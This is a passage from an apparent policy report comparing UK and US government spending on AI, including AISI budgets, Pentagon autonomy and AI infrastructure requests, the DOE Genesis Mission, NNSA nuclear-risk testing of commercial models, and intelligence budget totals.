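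Teams normally keep their budgets when the British government reorganizes. In June 2025, for example, responsibility for government cybersecurity moved from the Cabinet Office to DSIT, and that year's Supplementary Estimate moved the money too. A reorganization is therefore unlikely to eliminate AISI's allocation. The greater risk is that new ministers and officials, who also have to run trade and business policy, will use the department's freedom to reallocate money. The change has not hurt AISI so far, since the extra £120 million came three months after it.

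### Staff, computing and grants

AISI had grown to more than 100 technical staff and tested over 30 advanced models by the end of 2025/26, according to DSIT's annual report (2026). DSIT also credits it with access agreements with the major AI developers and with Inspect, a free software platform that other organizations now use to run evaluations.

The published budget is a single total, with no split between pay, computing, contracts and grants. A rough calculation suggests pay for technical staff is not the largest part. If 100 specialists each cost £200,000 a year, including pension and overheads, the total would be £20 million, less than a third of the £69 million budget for 2025/26. Even at £300,000 each, they would take up less than half. The rest has to cover managers and support staff, computing, outside contractors and research grants.

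DSIT committed £1 billion to a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers for researchers across the country. One of the new machines, Isambard-AI, opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025. Any time AISI gets on these machines adds to what it can do without appearing in its budget, but the £1 billion is not a measure of AISI's computing because other researchers use the machines too.

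AISI also funds outside researchers. Its first Challenge Fund after the name change offered £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 each, according to SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. That is enough for 25 projects at the maximum size. The grants support research on questions such as how to stop people misusing AI systems and how to keep humans in control of autonomous ones.

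The Alignment Project, which funds research into methods for making AI systems pursue the goals that people give them, is larger. In a written answer to Parliament, the AI minister described it as a funding consortium that will distribute up to £27 million (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Partners contribute part of this money, so adding the full £27 million to AISI's budget would overstate AISI's resources. AISI's own contribution may already be included in its annual total, so adding even that could count the same money twice.

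The new AI Biosecurity Lab raises a similar problem. According to HM Treasury, the government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic are to supply up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits are for the lab rather than AISI. They can't be used to pay salaries, and their stated value depends on prices that the two companies set.

### Security spending on AI

British defense spending on AI is harder to add up because the Ministry of Defence mostly buys AI as part of larger projects. For example, alongside the Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, it promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web," a network to connect sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027. AI is meant to help find and choose targets faster, but the money also has to pay for communications, data systems and other software.

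The same difficulty arises with the £400 million in the October 2026 budget to equip the Army with new drones. That is more than AISI will receive over four years, even with the extra £120 million. Professional Security reports the sum without specifying how much is for AI. Some drones rely on AI to navigate or recognize objects, while others are mainly airframes, batteries and cameras under human control. Counting the full £400 million as AI spending would exaggerate the total, but leaving it out would miss one of the main ways armed forces acquire AI.

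The intelligence agencies publish even less about their AI spending. MI5, MI6 and GCHQ share a budget of several billion pounds a year, the Single Intelligence Account, which has no public line for AI. Part of their AI work is public because it has a civilian purpose. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, is getting a £70 million center that will use AI tools to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy.

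| Program | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, original plan | £240 million over four years | Testing AI models and related research |
| AISI, October 2026 addition | £120 million, no stated period | The same work, plus technical standards |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | £100 million for an AI lab, £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures |
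| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | AI tools for finding security flaws |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | AI agents for cyber defense |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Investigating and responding to rogue AI agents |
| Army drones | £400 million | Equipment, with no stated AI share |
| Digital targeting web | More than £1 billion | A military network in which AI is one component |
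| Single Intelligence Account | Several billion pounds a year | All spending by the three agencies |

Only the first six rows are AI programs, and even among these, the biosecurity money is partly for other things. The last three rows are totals that include an unknown amount of AI spending, so adding up the table would not give total security spending on AI.

Civilian money also reaches defense companies. The Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI firms, received up to £500 million from the science department's 2025 settlement, and the October 2026 budget added £140 million. In November 2026 the unit's fund joined the National Security Strategic Investment Fund in backing Agon, a British startup. Agon is building a "virtual battlefield" in which developers can train and test autonomous defense systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic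 Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence*. One use is checking that an AI tool still works after an enemy has disrupted its communications.

The $70 million investment round included money from private investors, so the total does not show how much the government paid. The deal is a small example of both a civilian AI budget funding defense work and defense AI money funding testing. Agon's simulations would test whether military systems perform reliably, whereas AISI looks for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards in general-purpose models.

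AISI's budget is small even compared with other civilian AI funding. UKRI has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI from 2026 to 2030, or about £400 million a year. This money is for research into areas such as explainable and energy-efficient AI and for turning the results into products and services. AISI's original £240 million for the same years is 15 percent of UKRI's commitment, and the October addition would raise that to 22.5 percent if the government spends it all by 2030.

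## What the Pentagon requests and receives for AI

Like Britain's Ministry of Defence, the Pentagon buys most of its AI as part of larger purchases. It has no single AI budget, and a project draws on different accounts as it matures. Research, development, test and evaluation money pays for building and testing a prototype. Procurement money buys the finished drones or servers, and operation and maintenance money covers running costs such as rented computing. For FY2027 the Pentagon requested $343.7 billion for research and $413.1 billion for procurement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). Both sums include AI spending, but neither has an AI subtotal.

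The Pentagon also divides its research account by stage of work, with codes from 6.1 to 6.8. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the first three codes are for science and technology, while 6.4, 6.5 and 6.7 apply existing knowledge to current or near-term needs. Code 6.6 is for management and support, and 6.8 is for software pilot programs. AI programs appear at almost every stage, so anyone who wants a total has to pick them out line by line.

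The names of budget lines are a poor guide to AI spending. In the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), which lists every unclassified research line, three Army lines have "artificial intelligence and machine learning" in their names. They received $68.2 million in FY2026, but the FY2027 request includes nothing for them. The Army has not given up on AI, so it has presumably moved the work to lines with other names. Classified programs make up $58.7 billion of the FY2027 research request, about a sixth of the total, and the table does not show what they are for.

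Records of past spending are unreliable too. The Pentagon has just failed its ninth audit and hopes to have clean books in 2028, according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

### The $13.4 billion request for FY2026

The Pentagon published one total, for FY2026, when it requested $13.4 billion for "AI and autonomy." CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025) calls this the first dedicated budget line for these technologies. The figure appeared in a briefing, however, and matches no entry in the research table. Officials had added up money from many separate programs.

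| Part of the FY2026 request | Amount |
|---|---|
| Aerial drones | $9.4 billion |
| Maritime autonomous vehicles | $1.7 billion |
| Underwater systems | $734 million |
| Autonomous ground vehicles | $210 million |
| Software and cross-domain integration | $1.2 billion |
| AI and automation technologies | $200 million |

The four kinds of vehicle account for about $12.0 billion, or 90 percent of the total. CDO Magazine mentions the $200 million for AI and automation after its list of parts, and it's unclear whether the Pentagon counted it in the $13.4 billion. It probably did, because the other five parts add up to only $13.24 billion, and the $200 million brings the sum to $13.44 billion.

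Most of the $13.4 billion was therefore for uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines. As with the British Army's drones, AI may account for only a small share of their cost. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* calls the $13.4 billion a request for "autonomous systems," which is more accurate. The parts that are clearly software or AI come to about $1.4 billion.

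### What the Pentagon received for FY2026

Congress never voted on the $13.4 billion as a single sum, and the Pentagon's tables don't include an enacted total for "AI and autonomy." Some of the individual programs can be traced. They received money from both the regular FY2026 appropriation and the 2025 reconciliation law, which MeriTalk reports added roughly $150 billion for defense.

| Research line, millions of dollars | FY2026 regular appropriation | FY2026 reconciliation money | FY2027 regular request | FY2027 reconciliation request |
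|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | 0 | 225.9 | 1,000.0 | 53,599.7 |
| Alpha-1 | 395.9 | 250.0 | 969.8 | 500.0 |
| Enterprise Platforms and Capabilities | 387.2 | 0 | 481.8 | 0 |
| Chief Digital and AI Office, demonstrations | 9.1 | 5.0 | 11.2 | 0 |
| Three Army AI lines | 68.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unmanned System Common Development | 12.0 | 1,000.0 | 2.0 | 34.6 |

Reconciliation supplied about $1.5 billion of the $2.4 billion that these lines received in FY2026. The largest single amount, $1 billion for developing uncrewed systems, went to a program with a regular budget of $12 million. The reconciliation figures come from the Pentagon's spending plan, so they don't show how much it has committed.

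Alpha-1 is the closest thing in the table to a general AI program. It pays for shared tools and prototypes that help the armed forces adopt AI, according to HigherGov's *Alpha-1 Development Activities*, a summary of the budget documents by a company that tracks government contracts. The Pentagon requested $582.6 million for it in FY2026. The regular appropriation was about a third lower, but the reconciliation money raised the total above the request, to $645.9 million.

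Enterprise Platforms and Capabilities funds data, analytics and AI tools for the whole department. HigherGov's *Enterprise Platform and Capabilities Software Pilot Program* gives the FY2026 request as $402.8 million, and Congress provided $387.2 million. Unlike the drone programs, this line depends entirely on regular appropriations in both years.

### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

In April 2026 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (some reports call it the Defense Autonomous Working Group), which had received $225.9 million the year before. The Group, which the Pentagon set up in 2025, took over Replicator, a Biden-era program to acquire thousands of cheap drones. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes it as a little-known office that works with US commandos to test and evaluate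 systems.

The increase is 24,070 percent, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. That number exaggerates the growth in military spending on drones, because most of the FY2026 drone money was in other programs. A fairer comparison uses all the drone and counter-drone requests. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for counter-drone equipment in FY2026, a total of $16.5 billion. For FY2027 it sought $53.6 billion through the Group and another $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced aircraft that fly alongside crewed ones, a total of $74.6 billion. The FY2027 total is about four and a half times the FY2026 total, although its categories are somewhat broader.

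Only $1 billion of the Group's request is in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depends on a new reconciliation law. In the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the Pentagon divides the $53.6 billion by purpose:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems and encouraging industry to make more | $16.85 billion |
| Defense against enemy drones | $14.40 billion |
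| Logistics under attack | $13.53 billion |
| Software that lets autonomous systems work together | $4.50 billion |
| Personnel, training and exercises | $4.32 billion |

The logistics money is for leased sites, thousands of container platforms and commercial shipping. The counter-drone money would extend protection to more than 250 sites. Only the $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy," about 8 percent of the total, is mainly for software. It covers the control software and interfaces that would let a commander give a group of drones an objective without directing each one. The other categories certainly include AI, for example in systems that recognize an approaching drone, but the overview doesn't include its cost.

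Jules Hurst, the official acting as Pentagon comptroller, told reporters that the Group looks for the best technology, tests it with companies and gives them feedback, while the armed services would carry out many of these programs. The whole $54.6 billion is nevertheless in the research account. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney defended this choice by saying that drones change within weeks, so the Pentagon would buy improved versions in small numbers instead of one fixed design in bulk.

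Hurst gave Breaking Defense and other outlets three reasons for relying on reconciliation. The Pentagon has more freedom over when to commit such money, the request included large one-time increases, and the technology was changing quickly. These are reasonable arguments for a single large purchase of drones but less convincing for training operators and maintaining equipment, which cost money every year. The overview describes the $53.6 billion as a "multi-year investment," so even if Congress approved all of it, the Group would not necessarily spend that much in FY2027.

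### The $46 billion for AI infrastructure

The Pentagon's largest request that is plainly for AI is $46 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure." The money would pay for a shared system to replace the separate clusters of AI chips that Pentagon offices have bought as they needed them. The plan includes a central facility for training models, regional computing centers in the United States and abroad, and small data centers in containers that troops can take into the field.

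The Pentagon split this request among three budget lines, and only one of them, for $4.2 billion, carries the program's name in the procurement tables. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* treats that amount as the program's whole budget.

| Where the money is | Account | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary of Defense, "Major Equipment" | Procurement | $29.5 billion |
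| Defense Information Systems Agency, operating budget | Operation and maintenance | $12.3 billion |
| Defense Information Systems Agency, "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" | Procurement | $4.2 billion |
| Total | | $46.0 billion |

The Defense Information Systems Agency runs much of the military's computing and communications. The largest share, $29.5 billion, is in a general equipment line for the secretary's office that also includes $1 billion for an investment fund. An attachment to the Department of War's overview connects all three amounts to the infrastructure program.

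All $46 billion depends on reconciliation. The $4.2 billion line had no money in FY2025 or FY2026, as Defence Blog points out, so Congress has no past spending on it to examine. The Pentagon's overview describes the purposes in one paragraph and doesn't give the number of chips or data centers, their locations or the cost of running them after the first year. Officials describe the infrastructure as government-owned, but the same paragraph includes "contractor owned contractor operated capabilities," so some of the money would pay companies for computing they own.

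The Pentagon also requested $2.4 billion in reconciliation money for "AI-Enabled Deterrence," whose details are classified. It placed this money in a research line for joint military operations that received $3.3 million in FY2026. A further $500 million would go to Alpha-1 for high-priority projects, such as automating cyber operations and writing intelligence reports with AI. These requests and those for the Group and the infrastructure make up the $102.5 billion that the Pentagon sought through reconciliation for "next generation technology and autonomy."

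By comparison, the regular FY2027 request for the lines in the earlier table comes to about $2.5 billion. The armed services have other drone and software programs in their regular budgets, so the full figure is higher. But almost all the large AI figures in news reports about the FY2027 budget are for money the Pentagon can get only if Congress passes a separate law.

### How Congress has responded

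Appropriators in both chambers objected to funding the military through reconciliation. The House committee's defense bill, released in June 2026, provides about $1 trillion (Insinna, 2026, *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*). In the accompanying report, the committee called the reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated." It argued that equipment the military buys every year should be in the annual bill, because reconciliation has its own timetable, goes through other committees and needs a separate approval. Senate appropriators raised similar doubts that month, and Novelly (2026) reported in *‘A terrible risk’* that another defense reconciliation bill looked less likely.

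The committees also have an interest of their own, because appropriators control the annual bills, while reconciliation gives other committees much of the say over defense money and makes it harder to attach yearly conditions. Still, the appropriators' warnings about the risk have turned out to be sound. Lawmakers had not advanced the reconciliation package by mid-November, according to UA.News' *US Senate subcommittee proposes $1.1 trillion for defense in 2027*.

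The Senate Appropriations Committee's November draft moves nearly $69 billion into regular appropriations, about a fifth of the $350 billion reconciliation request. The committee's Republican majority, in its summary *Defense, 2027*, gives "stable, sustainable, and predictable funding" as the reason for the shift. Mitch McConnell, who chairs the defense subcommittee, said that deterring the country's enemies was a bigger project than "one-time surges of cash," according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

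Munitions get the most money, with $40.6 billion for new multiyear contracts, and the Golden Dome missile defense project gets $9.4 billion. The draft has $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone equipment, including an additional $3 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to MeriTalk. Another $2 billion is for a joint task force to stop enemy drones. If the Group's $3 billion is on top of the $1 billion in the regular request, it would have $4 billion, about 7 percent of what the Pentagon wanted but almost 18 times what the Group received in FY2026.

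MeriTalk does not list AI infrastructure among the priorities that the Senate draft would fund through regular appropriations. The $46 billion request equals two-thirds of the $69 billion shift, so the draft can't fund anything close to all of it alongside munitions and missile defense. The bill may include a smaller sum for computing. For now, reconciliation is the only visible source of money for the infrastructure request.

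Total defense funding in the Senate draft is close to the regular request, so the committee had to cut other programs to fit in the $69 billion. Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators’ $1.07 Trillion Defense Bill Shifts $69 Billion From Reconciliation Request* reports cuts to shipbuilding and research. The draft has about $203 billion for research, compared with $218.8 billion in the Pentagon's regular request. Since most of the Pentagon's named AI programs are in the research account, some of them could lose money even though the bill adds to the Group's funding.

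The chances of a large reconciliation bill are now poor. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said in November that a $350 billion package was "not going to happen," according to Newsroom America. He thought any bill would have to be much smaller and cover the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defense budget. The money would replace what the military has already used, leaving little for new AI programs. From January, Republicans will also lack the majorities to pass a reconciliation bill on their own.

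A stopgap at FY2026 rates would fund little of either of the two big requests. The infrastructure program would be a new start, which stopgaps generally bar. The Group had no regular appropriation in FY2026, so it would presumably have to rely on what is left of its 2025 reconciliation money until Congress passed a full-year bill or granted it an exception, known as an anomaly.

### Money for testing AI

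Very little of the money described so far is for testing whether AI is safe or reliable. The Pentagon does test AI, but its budget documents mostly group that work with other testing or with development.

The Pentagon's clearest budget line for AI testing belonged to the Chief Digital and AI Office, which promotes the use of AI across the department. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities* links this line to testing AI for assurance, safety and performance. The line had $8.9 million in FY2025, slightly less than CAISI's appropriation that year. The Pentagon requested nothing for it in FY2026 and moved the work into other programs. The testing may well have continued, perhaps with more money, but its cost no longer appears separately. The office's larger lines, which total hundreds of millions of dollars, now combine any testing with software development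 and data systems.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) advises the secretary on whether weapons and other military systems, including those that contain AI, work in realistic combat conditions. Federal law requires a yearly report on the results. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes the office's evaluations as independent, which matters because the military services and program offices have an interest in good results. The office's budget has no AI line. If it tests a drone, the cost covers the aircraft, its sensors and its weapons as well as the software that guides it.

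For FY2026 the Department of Defense requested $318.1 million for the office in regular appropriations and $98 million through reconciliation. Congress provided $336.1 million in the regular bill, but the Pentagon's plan for the reconciliation money included nothing for the office. For FY2027 the Pentagon requests $112.4 million, two-thirds less than Congress provided in the FY2026 regular bill.

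| Operational Test and Evaluation, millions of dollars | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational testing | 136.2 | 151.5 | 101.4 |
| Live-fire testing | 109.6 | 108.1 | 11.0 |
| Test activities and analyses | 102.9 | 76.5 | 0 |
| Total | 348.7 | 336.1 | 112.4 |

Live-fire testing examines how well equipment and crews survive attack and how effective weapons are, so that cut has little to do with AI. A new $9.0 million line for live-fire testing elsewhere in the research table suggests that some of the work is moving rather than ending. Even with that line included, the fall is 64 percent. The office would also lose the money for test activities and analyses and a third of the operational testing budget. Those cuts are more relevant to AI, because they would leave the office fewer resources to examine autonomous weapons just as the Pentagon tries to buy far more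 of them.

Other test budgets are growing quickly. The line for test and evaluation science and technology had $304.6 million in FY2025 and $1.67 billion in FY2026, including reconciliation money, and the FY2027 request is $3.83 billion. HigherGov's *Test & Evaluation Science & Technology* describes work on the radio links that carry data from a weapon in flight to the people testing it, and on sharing crowded radio frequencies at test ranges, so the increase does not indicate a surge in AI testing. Funding for a separate program that invests in major test facilities would rise from $807.5 million to $1.15 billion. The research table gives no AI share for either line.

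The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, does work closer to that of a frontier AI evaluator. Its AI Quantified program looks for mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can and can't do, and its SABER program is developing teams and tools to attack military AI systems and find their weaknesses. DARPA as a whole received $4.79 billion in FY2026, and the FY2027 request would give it $5.04 billion. The Department of War's research table divides that money into broad headings such as "Access and Awareness" and "Warfighting Performance," with no amounts for individual programs.

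The biggest potential source of testing money is the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Its $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy would pay for developing and testing control software together, and for using troops' experience to improve the next version. The Pentagon doesn't say how much of this is for testing. The tests would show whether a group of drones follows its orders and keeps working when conditions change. The office responsible for them would also be promoting the technology. The whole $4.5 billion is in the reconciliation request. If that fails, the Group will have to pay for this testing from its regular budget, where it competes with buying drones.

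## AI money at the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies

The Department of Energy tests commercial AI models for dangerous knowledge, a kind of work that hardly appears in the Pentagon's AI budget. Specialists at its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the semi-independent agency that maintains the country's nuclear warheads, check whether these models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. This testing is a small part of the department's AI work. NNSA also uses AI to maintain the warheads, and the department's civilian science office builds supercomputers and funds researchers who use AI.

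AI spending on science is fairly easy to trace, but the budget summaries give no AI total for weapons work or for the testing of commercial models.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The Department of Energy's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification* describes a single system that would combine the department's supercomputers, scientific data and AI models. Researchers would train models on scientific data and build agents that test hypotheses and automate laboratory work. A shared platform called the American Science Cloud would give them access to these tools.

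Genesis began without a defined budget. According to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, most of the money comes from the department's regular appropriations, including money for work that the Office of Science already funded. Some comes from the laboratories' own research funds. The 2025 reconciliation law added $150 million for civilian AI research.

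The largest new request is $1.2 billion for the Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which the department set up in November 2025 to oversee Genesis. The money would help pay for several supercomputers at the department's Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

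In effect, the administration asked Congress to pay for most of that $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers by cutting other science. The request would cut the Office of Science by $1.11 billion, from $8.25 billion to $7.14 billion. The existing computing program would lose about 1 percent of its funding, and biological and environmental research would lose 54 percent. The total budget for all the offices that report to the under secretary for science would rise by only $116 million, or 1.4 percent.

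| Money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian AI research | $150 million | One-time, from the 2025 reconciliation law |
| Advanced Scientific Computing Research, FY2026 | $1,116 million | Enacted |
| Advanced Scientific Computing Research, FY2027 | $1,104 million | Requested |
| Advanced Scientific Computing Research, FY2027 | About $1,180 million | House committee bill |
| Office of AI and Quantum, FY2027 | $1,200 million | Requested; the House committee bill has nothing |
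| Genesis work in three offices, FY2027 | Up to about $468 million | Senate draft |

The computing program in the table runs Frontier and Aurora, which were the second and third fastest supercomputers in the world in November 2025. It also funds mathematics, networks and quantum research, so its budget is not all for AI.

The House Appropriations Committee gave the new office no money but raised the Office of Science's budget to $8.525 billion. It says part of the increase is for AI, including Genesis. The committee puts the increase over FY2026 at $125 million, while the House Science Committee puts it at $275 million. The $150 million difference matches the amount from the 2021 infrastructure law that the department leaves out of its FY2026 total.

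The Senate draft would cap funding for Genesis work at about $467.8 million across three offices, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. FedScoop reports that both chambers rejected the $1.2 billion request, though the Senate version is still a draft. The cap is not directly comparable with the request, which was for one new office and its supercomputers.

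Genesis could continue without a separate budget for the new office. AIP reports that the heads of the Office of Science's computing and basic energy sciences programs already lead key parts of the mission. Congress has also protected the Office of Science from a cut almost exactly the size of the one now proposed. The administration wanted to cut its funding by $1.1 billion for FY2026, but the final agreement raised it, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee.

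The department announced $320 million in Genesis investments in December 2025 and later opened a competition for more than $293 million, FedScoop reports. By October 2026 its first-year portfolio had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). These sums may come from the appropriations and reconciliation money already in the table, so adding them could count the same money twice.

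### Whose $5 billion it is

In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed science. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the money would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). The pledge is therefore not a new Department of Energy budget, although that department leads Genesis. FedScoop reports that around 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion in total.

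The agencies are to spend the pledged money on research awards, scientific datasets and facilities. It would come from their own research budgets, so the pledge mostly redirects existing money. Kratsios acknowledged at the same hearing that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. The National Science Foundation's contribution is particularly uncertain, given the proposed cut to its budget.

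Neither Kovac nor FedScoop says what period the $5 billion covers, so it can't be reliably converted to an annual figure. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs Genesis, calls the mission "a decade-long endeavor." Spread evenly over ten years, $5 billion would be $500 million a year across all the agencies. If they spent it in one year, it would equal 57 percent of the National Science Foundation's FY2026 budget.

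*Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil has disputed claims that his office at the Department of Energy is diverting research funds to Genesis. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as diversion. Researchers lose nothing if a program that already funded AI for materials science now calls that work part of Genesis, but some lose funding if the program replaces a grant for laboratory experiments with an AI project. A spending total for Genesis wouldn't separate these cases.

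Companies have promised another $2.5 billion in contributions that include computing, model access and tokens (the units in which AI companies charge for use). As with the credits for Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, the value depends partly on the companies' own prices.

### AI in the nuclear weapons program

NNSA accounts for $32.8 billion of the department's $53.9 billion request for FY2027. Holt and Normand (2026), in *Energy and Water Development*, calculate that this is 29 percent more than the $25.4 billion Congress enacted for FY2026. Hill Heat's *Budget Request for the Department of Energy for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which reproduces the administration's summary, gives an increase of 12 percent because it counts reconciliation money in the FY2026 base. The difference implies that NNSA had about $3.8 billion of that money in FY2026.

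Neither percentage measures AI spending. NNSA's budget pays for warheads, factories, naval reactors and efforts to stop the spread of nuclear material. The clearest public AI figure is the $115 million Congress provided in the 2025 reconciliation law to speed up nuclear security work using AI. Like the $150 million for civilian science, this was one-time money. It doesn't cover all of NNSA's AI spending, because the laboratories also use AI in programs they fund from regular appropriations.

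A total would be hard to calculate, partly because AI shares computers with other work. NNSA's El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, was the world's fastest supercomputer in November 2025. The United States has not exploded a nuclear device since 1992, so weapons scientists use machines like this to simulate how aging warheads would behave. They can also train an AI model on the results of earlier simulations and use it for quick approximations. Both jobs run on the same processors, so AI's share of the machine's cost would depend on how the laboratory divided its running time, which could change from month to month.

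The weapons laboratories also use commercial models, which makes them customers of some of the companies whose models the government tests. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, for scientists at the three laboratories.

Defense Daily reports that the Senate draft would give the whole Department of Energy $54.2 billion, slightly more than the administration requested. That total doesn't show what would happen to AI funding at NNSA.

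### Testing commercial models for nuclear risks

A tester has to know the correct answer to a question about nuclear weapon design to judge whether a model got it right. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes such information secret, as "Restricted Data", from the moment it exists, even if it comes from someone outside the government. A good test question can also be sensitive, because it may reveal which step in building a weapon is the hardest. A transcript of a model's correct answer can be sensitive too.

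NIST does most of its work for public use, but the national laboratories have weapon designers with security clearances, records from decades of weapons work, and computers that are approved for secret information and cut off from the internet. If they have a model's weights, they can run the model on those computers and ask it questions that would be unsafe to type into a public chatbot. Several laboratories also have specialists in chemical and biological weapons.

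CAISI can use these resources without owning them. In November 2024 it began chairing a task force on testing AI for national security risks, which included the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories, the Pentagon, and the National Security Agency (NSA). If a laboratory pays for its experts' time from its own budget, the cost does not appear in CAISI's $10 million. Federal spending on this testing is therefore higher than CAISI's budget, but nobody outside the government can tell by how much.

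NNSA also works directly with developers. In April 2024 its experts began testing Anthropic's Claude in a Top Secret computing environment to see whether it would reveal dangerous nuclear information. NNSA and Anthropic later developed a classifier, a second AI system that flags conversations with Claude that may be about building a nuclear weapon.

NNSA could not release secret examples, and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. NNSA instead drew up a list of warning signs that people without clearances could use to tell weapons work from ordinary discussion of nuclear power, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier, then tested it on a few hundred artificial prompts.

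In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons-related prompts and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones. The company summarized this preliminary result as 96 percent accuracy.

The test produced no false alarms, but it was too small to rule out occasional ones. If it used 150 harmless prompts, for example, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2 percent. When Anthropic began using the classifier on real conversations, the classifier flagged some harmless ones, including discussions of news from the Middle East. A further review, which looked at related conversations together, identified these as harmless.

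Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, raised a more basic objection to the project in October 2025. If a model's training data contained no sensitive nuclear information, she argued, its failure to produce any does not show that the testers' questions were thorough. She is right on this point, but it may still be useful to know that a particular model lacks the information. Testers would have to repeat the work for a model with different training data or stronger scientific reasoning. The classifier's score measures how well Anthropic can spot suspicious requests, not what information Claude has.

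Anthropic's description of the project doesn't include its cost. The NNSA office involved works to counter terrorism and the spread of weapons, and the agency normally funds such work from its nonproliferation account. The House committee's bill has $2.08 billion for that account in FY2027. Funding for a few specialists to test AI models would be a tiny part of that, so one can infer almost nothing about the testing from a rise or fall in the account.

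The department's cybersecurity office also has an AI program for protecting energy infrastructure, called AI-FORTS. The administration wants to cut the office's budget from $190 million to $160.2 million, while the House committee would leave it unchanged. The House Science Committee lists AI-FORTS among the office's priorities but gives no separate amount for it. Some members of Congress want the department to do much more of the government's testing of frontier models.

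### The two published intelligence totals

The government publishes even less about AI at the intelligence agencies. Each year it releases one total for the National Intelligence Program and one for the Military Intelligence Program. The national program pays for work that serves the whole government, including the CIA's work and most of the NSA's. The military program pays for intelligence the armed forces need for their own operations.

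The administration requested $81.9 billion for the national intelligence program for FY2027, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's statement *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026). The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* gives $50.0 billion for the military intelligence program. The Congressional Research Service has the totals for earlier years.

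| Billions of dollars | National program | Military program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024, appropriated | 76.5 | 29.8 | 106.3 |
| FY2025, requested | 73.4 | 28.2 | 101.6 |
| FY2026, requested | 81.9 | 33.6 | 115.5 |
| FY2027, requested | 81.9 | 50.0 | 131.9 |

Congress appropriated $73.3 billion for the National Intelligence Program for FY2025 (Edwards, 2025, *ODNI Discloses $73.3B FY25 Appropriated Budget for Intelligence Program*). That was almost exactly the amount requested, but $3.2 billion less than the year before.

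The FY2027 request for the national program is flat in cash terms, while the military request is 49 percent higher than in FY2026. The Pentagon's announcement does not explain the increase, which could be due to spending on AI, satellites, drones or current military operations. Some of the increase may depend on the reconciliation bill, which Congress now seems unlikely to pass.

A 2007 law requires the director of national intelligence to publish the National Intelligence Program's appropriated total within 30 days of the end of each fiscal year, and a later law requires publication of the budget request, according to ODNI's *IC Budget*. No statute makes the secretary of defense publish the Military Intelligence Program's total, according to the Congressional Research Service, so a future secretary could stop releasing it.

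Most of this money is inside the defense budget, so adding the $131.9 billion to the Pentagon's budget would count much of it twice.

### Where inference about intelligence AI stops

The public text of the yearly intelligence authorization acts can show that Congress wants an agency to do something with AI, but usually not how much money the agency has for it. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* explains that the amounts are in a classified schedule, which goes to the appropriations committees and the president.

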